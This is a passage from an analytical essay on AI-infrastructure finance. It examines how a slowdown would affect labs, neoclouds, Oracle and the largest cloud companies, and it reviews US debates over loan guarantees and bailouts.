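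At 85 per cent the lenders lose nothing, but they can usually stop the subsidiary from passing its spare cash to the parent, which needs it to pay its own bonds. The parent's bondholders could therefore face losses before the chip lenders do, which helps explain why CoreWeave's parent company paid so much more to borrow than its subsidiaries did.

At 75 per cent the lenders would turn to a guarantor, if they had one, but guarantees often come with conditions. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that the $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus applies only once financing, land, power and chip orders are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a campus that never gets going, and they mean a developer whose funding collapsed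 early could not rely on the guarantee.

Lenders would charge more for new loans, even if a guarantor had repaid them in full, because they would have seen a take-or-pay contract pay only 75 cents on the dollar. A developer that never dealt with the lab might then cancel a campus that was no longer profitable at the higher interest rate. The cancellation would hurt builders and chip makers, but the chips already running would face less new competition, so their rents would eventually recover.

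### What each kind of company would do

The same slowdown could mean a delayed campus for one company and bankruptcy for another. The table gives the conditions for four outcomes.

| | Slower building | Renegotiated contracts | Write-downs | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | The lab stops signing contracts, or suppliers deliver late | Investors will not fill the gap and suppliers have no better customer | Leased chips will not earn back their recorded cost | Investors refuse and suppliers grant too little relief |
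| Neoclouds | Unsecured lenders want rates the company cannot afford | A big customer asks for relief and the lenders agree to it | Chips rented to one customer fail the accounting test on their own | A big customer stops paying, or a loan falls due when nobody will replace it |
| Oracle | Customers stop paying in advance, or suppliers withdraw credit | OpenAI cannot pay in full and nobody else wants the space | Data centres built for OpenAI lose much of their expected income | OpenAI pays very little while the bond market is closed to Oracle |
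| Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta | Managers expect poor returns | They mostly grant relief as suppliers | Chips wear out faster than planned, or stakes in labs lose value | Their older businesses fail too |

For labs, the effect of a slowdown depends mainly on how firmly their contracts bind them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The count must be incomplete, since Anthropic's own filing lists $900.9 billion of obligations. The count marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, though Anthropic can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms.

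An American court can let a bankrupt company drop even a non-cancellable contract, which leaves the supplier with an unsecured claim for damages. A supplier that expected 20 cents on the dollar from such a claim would have a strong reason to accept 75 cents now. A lab with a working product and paying customers would therefore probably renegotiate before it failed, unless its suppliers could not agree on how to divide the losses.

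Many neoclouds are already building more slowly than they planned. Nscale, which has promised capacity to Anthropic, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August 2026 and planned nearly 500,000, Parekh reports. A company that has not yet borrowed the money can delay to lower its risk of default, but delay doesn't help one that has already bought the chips. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, doubts that contracts with OpenAI will cause the big cloud companies much trouble soon. He thinks companies that mainly rent out computing could be more exposed if the shortage eases, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*).

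The harm to Oracle would depend heavily on when a slowdown came. The company expects positive free cash flow from about the start of 2028 and more than $30 billion in the year to May 2029, when it also expects to start funding its own growth (Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI averages about $60 billion a year. If OpenAI paid only 75 per cent of that, Oracle would lose $15 billion a year, or about half of its expected free cash flow. It could survive that loss in 2029, but in 2027 it would still be paying for construction, and losing its investment-grade rating would be a more immediate danger than default.

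Oracle could also lose its investment-grade rating while OpenAI was still paying in full. Rating agencies would probably cut Oracle's rating as soon as they doubted OpenAI's ability to pay, which might be long before OpenAI missed a payment. Oracle would then have to refinance its old bonds at junk rates.

The other four hyperscalers could take large paper losses without running short of cash. Alphabet, for example, owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic before the listing. At Anthropic's early December value, that stake would be worth almost $200 billion. If the value halved, Alphabet would lose almost $100 billion on paper. It wouldn't have to pay out any cash, though its shares would probably fall.

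### Why cuts by the strongest companies would do the most damage

Based on the quarterly and yearly figures given earlier, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were generating about $650 billion a year from their operations in 2026, after wages, interest and most rent. They planned to spend $740 billion on buildings and equipment, so they needed outside money only because they were building so much. Cutting that spending by about 13 per cent would have let them fund the rest themselves, and cutting it by a third would have left them with about $150 billion left over.

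Their future leases do little to change this. The four had about $980 billion of leases that had not yet started. Spread over 18 years, that is roughly $55 billion a year, or less than a tenth of their operating cash flow.

Cutting spending takes time, however. Alphabet had $213 billion of purchase commitments due within a year, more than the cash its operations generate annually, although much of that was open purchase orders. A hyperscaler that decided in January to cut spending might still be taking deliveries in December. It could borrow to pay for them, but a neocloud probably could not.

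If AI revenue disappointed, it would be sensible for each of the four hyperscalers to cut spending, but the cuts would reduce other companies' income. Chip makers would sell less just as they had to honor their guarantees to lenders. Neoclouds would lose the customers whose creditworthiness makes their loans affordable. Labs would get less generous terms from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both their shareholders and their suppliers. The hyperscalers are the companies least likely to miss a payment, but their cuts could cause others to miss theirs, even if the hyperscalers broke no contracts.

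In 2026, Microsoft provided a small example of a customer giving up rented AI capacity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reports that Microsoft declined to renew a contract with Oracle and had been switching off the capacity for months. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) reports that the deal dated from 2023, used older Nvidia chips and served Bing, and that newer agreements between the companies would probably continue. Nobody has published the deal's value, and customers routinely give up old chips. Oracle still has to find a new user for them, though, and in a slump other providers would be looking for customers at the same time.

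The four companies may also keep building for too long. PIMCO says telecom companies overbuilt in the 1990s partly because each feared falling behind. The same fear probably makes a spending cut less likely in any given quarter but larger when it happens.

NOTUS's *Treasury Has an Internal Report* describes a draft report in which career analysts at the US Treasury also expected an AI downturn to be gradual. They predicted spending cuts, nervous investors and weaker growth, with less of an immediate crash than after the dotcom boom. They noted that fewer ordinary savers were backing AI than had backed dotcom companies, so large institutions would bear more of the losses. A Treasury spokesperson dismissed the findings as unvetted.

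### What could slow revenue or delay capacity

Cheap competition is already affecting prices. Large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers, according to Palazzolo's *It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting*. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to get a bigger commitment. Suppose a customer that spent $10 million last year now uses 30 per cent more tokens but pays 40 per cent less for each. Its bill falls to $7.8 million.

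Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push prices down further. A company that switches to one still needs chips to run it, so the lab loses the whole sale but a cloud company may gain a customer. Price competition would therefore hurt labs first and reach the cloud companies mainly through the labs' unpaid bills. PIMCO thinks AI could need far more computing than expected if efficiency improves quickly. That would help the owners of data centres, but not necessarily the labs that promised to rent them.

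Rules on new models would work differently, because a lab earns nothing from a blocked model but still has to pay its computing bills. For the imaginary lab, doubling its revenue a year late opened a $90 billion gap. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models, place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The White House had also begun to intervene in which products companies such as Anthropic could release, NOTUS reports.

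A voluntary pause would cost a lab as much as a slowdown in revenue, so labs that have signed large take-or-pay contracts have made it more expensive to pause out of caution. A pause would cost less if rivals had to stop too, because customers would have no newer model to switch to.

Local opposition and power shortages delay data centre capacity rather than demand for it. Parekh cites Financial Times research that found more than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, and a University of Pennsylvania poll in which more than 60 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area. Utility regulators were refusing grid connections to projects that did not bring their own power. In Britain, Microsoft reportedly withdrew as the main customer for Nscale's first data centre there, in Loughton, where the grid could not supply power until the 2030s. Nscale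 said its relationship with Microsoft had not changed.

When a building is late, the tenant usually starts paying rent later, so these delays mostly hurt developers and their lenders, and they help keep chips scarce. They can hurt a lab if its chips arrive before the buildings are ready. By the summer of 2027, Anthropic should have received about 70 per cent of the racks in the Apollo and Blackstone deal. Rent on those racks would be roughly $5.6 billion a year, based on the earlier estimate of $8 billion a year for the whole deal. If they sat idle for six months, Anthropic could owe about $2.8 billion in rent for that period.

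Higher interest rates affect everybody, but not equally. The yield on 30-year government bonds reached 5.31 per cent, the highest since 2007, and one Meta bond due in 2066 yielded well over 7 per cent (Patterson and Mallaby, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*). By October 6, ten-year government bonds yielded about 5.3 per cent (Zitron, *Credit Crunch*, 2026). Zitron expects labs to need at least $50 billion of new debt a year, probably with poor credit ratings.

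Higher interest rates raise the yearly payments on buildings more than those on chips. A twenty-year, $10 billion building loan costs about $940 million a year at 7 per cent and $1.02 billion at 8 per cent, an increase of 8 per cent. On a five-year chip loan of the same size, the yearly payment rises from $2.44 billion to $2.50 billion, less than 3 per cent, because most of each payment repays principal. Higher rates alone would therefore raise the cost of computing only slightly. They do more harm by pushing down share prices and cutting off credit to weak borrowers.

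Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to rising yields by suggesting that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. This might help the government sell its own long-term debt. But a company that borrows for five years at a time to pay for a twenty-year building has to refinance three times, so following the advice would make AI finance a little more like subprime mortgages.

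### Reasons to expect no reset soon

A mild slowdown would do little harm, because demand exceeded supply in 2026. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in one quarter. If its growth slowed, it could cut that spending before it had to renegotiate a long contract. The neoclouds that sold the short-term capacity would suffer first. Rapid growth also makes old mistakes smaller relative to revenue, since a $10 billion bill is a fifth of $50 billion in revenue and a tenth once revenue doubles.

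In its August 12 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI made the most specific argument that money would not run out. Anthropic announced a plan in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing, and Epoch AI traced nearly that much debt for the plan. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged, though suppliers covered part of the risk. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing.

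That study predates the autumn's stress. Its conclusion has held up well for Anthropic, which arranged another large chip-financing vehicle in October and raised more than $100 billion in November, but less well for CoreWeave and SB Energy. The study covers only one lab, which turned out to be an exceptional borrower, and its forecast of larger deals assumes that the labs and the market keep growing. It is evidence that investors will finance growth, but it does not cover what they would do if growth stopped.

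The big companies' finances are a better reason for calm. PIMCO finds that hyperscalers' capital spending is growing faster, relative to their assets, than telecom companies' did in the late 1990s, but that it takes a smaller share of their operating cash flow. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes bubble-like conditions in parts of the industry, including highly valued private labs and speculative data-centre projects, but finds that the largest public infrastructure companies have real revenue. Trouble could then be limited to the weakest companies if the strongest ones kept buying.

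Patterson and Mallaby cite a Bank of America survey in which almost 40 per cent of fund managers named hyperscalers' spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. Widespread worry can make a panic less likely, because cautious lenders demand better terms, but it can also mean that many of them would pull out at the same time.

### What governments have offered and refused

The American debate about a rescue began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made remarks about possible federal loan guarantees that the company later clarified. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, answered that there would be no federal bailout and that other companies would replace a lab that failed (Gill, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). Officials also told Bloomberg that a backstop was not on the table (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration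 Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, opposed a bailout too, according to Quartz.

Sacks's argument works if a single lab gets into trouble, because its customers could move to a rival within weeks. It is much weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic get into trouble together, because the two account for 89 per cent of the contracts that AIStockWire counted, and the cloud companies could not replace that demand quickly.

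Democrats in Congress want to rule out federal bailouts of AI companies in advance. On October 28, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a nonbinding resolution opposing such bailouts (Luckey (2026), *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The text (Casar (2026)) opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, Treasury money and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies and for financial companies exposed to them. It calls for failed companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, with priority for pension holders, and for executives found to have taken excessive risks to give up their gains, including yachts and survival bunkers. In November, Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

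Such promises affect prices today if lenders believe them. Suppose lenders expect to lose 4 per cent a year on loans to a weak developer. If they see a 50 per cent chance that the federal government would cover the losses, they expect to lose only 2 per cent and can charge two percentage points less. That saves the developer $200 million a year on a $10 billion loan and encourages it to build more.

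Lenders have reason to doubt promises not to bail out AI companies, however. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the bank rescue on September 29 and passed a revised version four days later. A 2010 law stops the Federal Reserve from using emergency loans to save a single insolvent company, but the Fed can still support whole markets. In 2020 it bought bonds issued by hundreds of companies, including Apple. A similar programme would lower borrowing costs for Amazon or Meta without having to be labelled an AI bailout.

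Other Democrats have asked for information first. A January letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), warned that AI companies were turning to "complex and opaque debt markets". Senator Elizabeth Warren later proposed a bill that would require financial companies to tell the Treasury about their exposure, NOTUS reports. This would help lenders see who held losses, which they could not do in 2007, but it would not prevent those losses.

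The US government has also been supporting the buildout. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists direct investments, tax credits and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant for Microsoft's data centres. In June 2026 the administration announced $17.5 billion in loans towards ten large reactors, which should start operating in the mid-2030s (McDermott and Daly, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, 2026). A $3.26 billion loan for the Texas grid followed in July (Patteson, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, 2026). The Pentagon has discussed lending about $5 billion to Fluidstack, Anthropic's landlord, to strengthen the supply of data-centre parts, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款* (2026).

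These four loans total about $27 billion, less than 4 per cent of what the four strongest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. They pay mostly for electricity and parts, which would be useful even if a lab failed. They would not help a lab that could not pay next month's bills.

The government's ties to AI companies may become closer. In November the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen technology companies "national champions", probably including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The status could give them access to government-backed money, mainly to help them win foreign contracts (Latchem (2026), in *Trump’s Bonkers Plot After Sex-Mad CEO Bombshell Revealed*). Trump has also raised the idea of the government taking stakes in AI companies. In Ohio the government controls the power for the campus that OpenAI plans to lease, and Commerce Secretary Howard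 Lutnick was helping to decide who would get it, according to Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026), in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*. A government that owns shares in a lab, or has built its power supply, would find it harder to let the lab fail.

Some people expect the state to end up with the risk anyway. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told CNBC that AI labs could deal with their liabilities only by asking the government to "nationalise us, please". *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) extends the argument to the private loans behind data centres, comparing them to Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company that the government took over in 2008. The prediction seems too confident. Fannie Mae supported millions of home loans, so no government could easily have let it collapse, whereas most losses on data-centre loans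 would fall on funds whose investors cannot withdraw their money quickly.

Support for faster construction could make a slump worse. Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Federal Reserve governor, and a co-author describe a bill in Congress that would remove environmental rules requiring public input on data centres, which they call the start of the AI bailout (Raskin and Karlsson (2026), in *Comments from the Editors*). Faster permits would help while computing capacity is scarce, but if demand had already slowed, they would add data centres to a market that already had too many. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, treats a crisis of over-investment separately from one caused by AI's success, such as mass job losses. The two would need nearly opposite policies on construction.

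Some public support would need no vote in Congress. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) points out that private equity firms own many of the insurers that hold AI-related loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders up to a limit, commonly $250,000 for an annuity. The funds raise this money from the surviving insurers, but many states let those insurers deduct some of the cost from their taxes, so taxpayers would pay part of the bill over several years.
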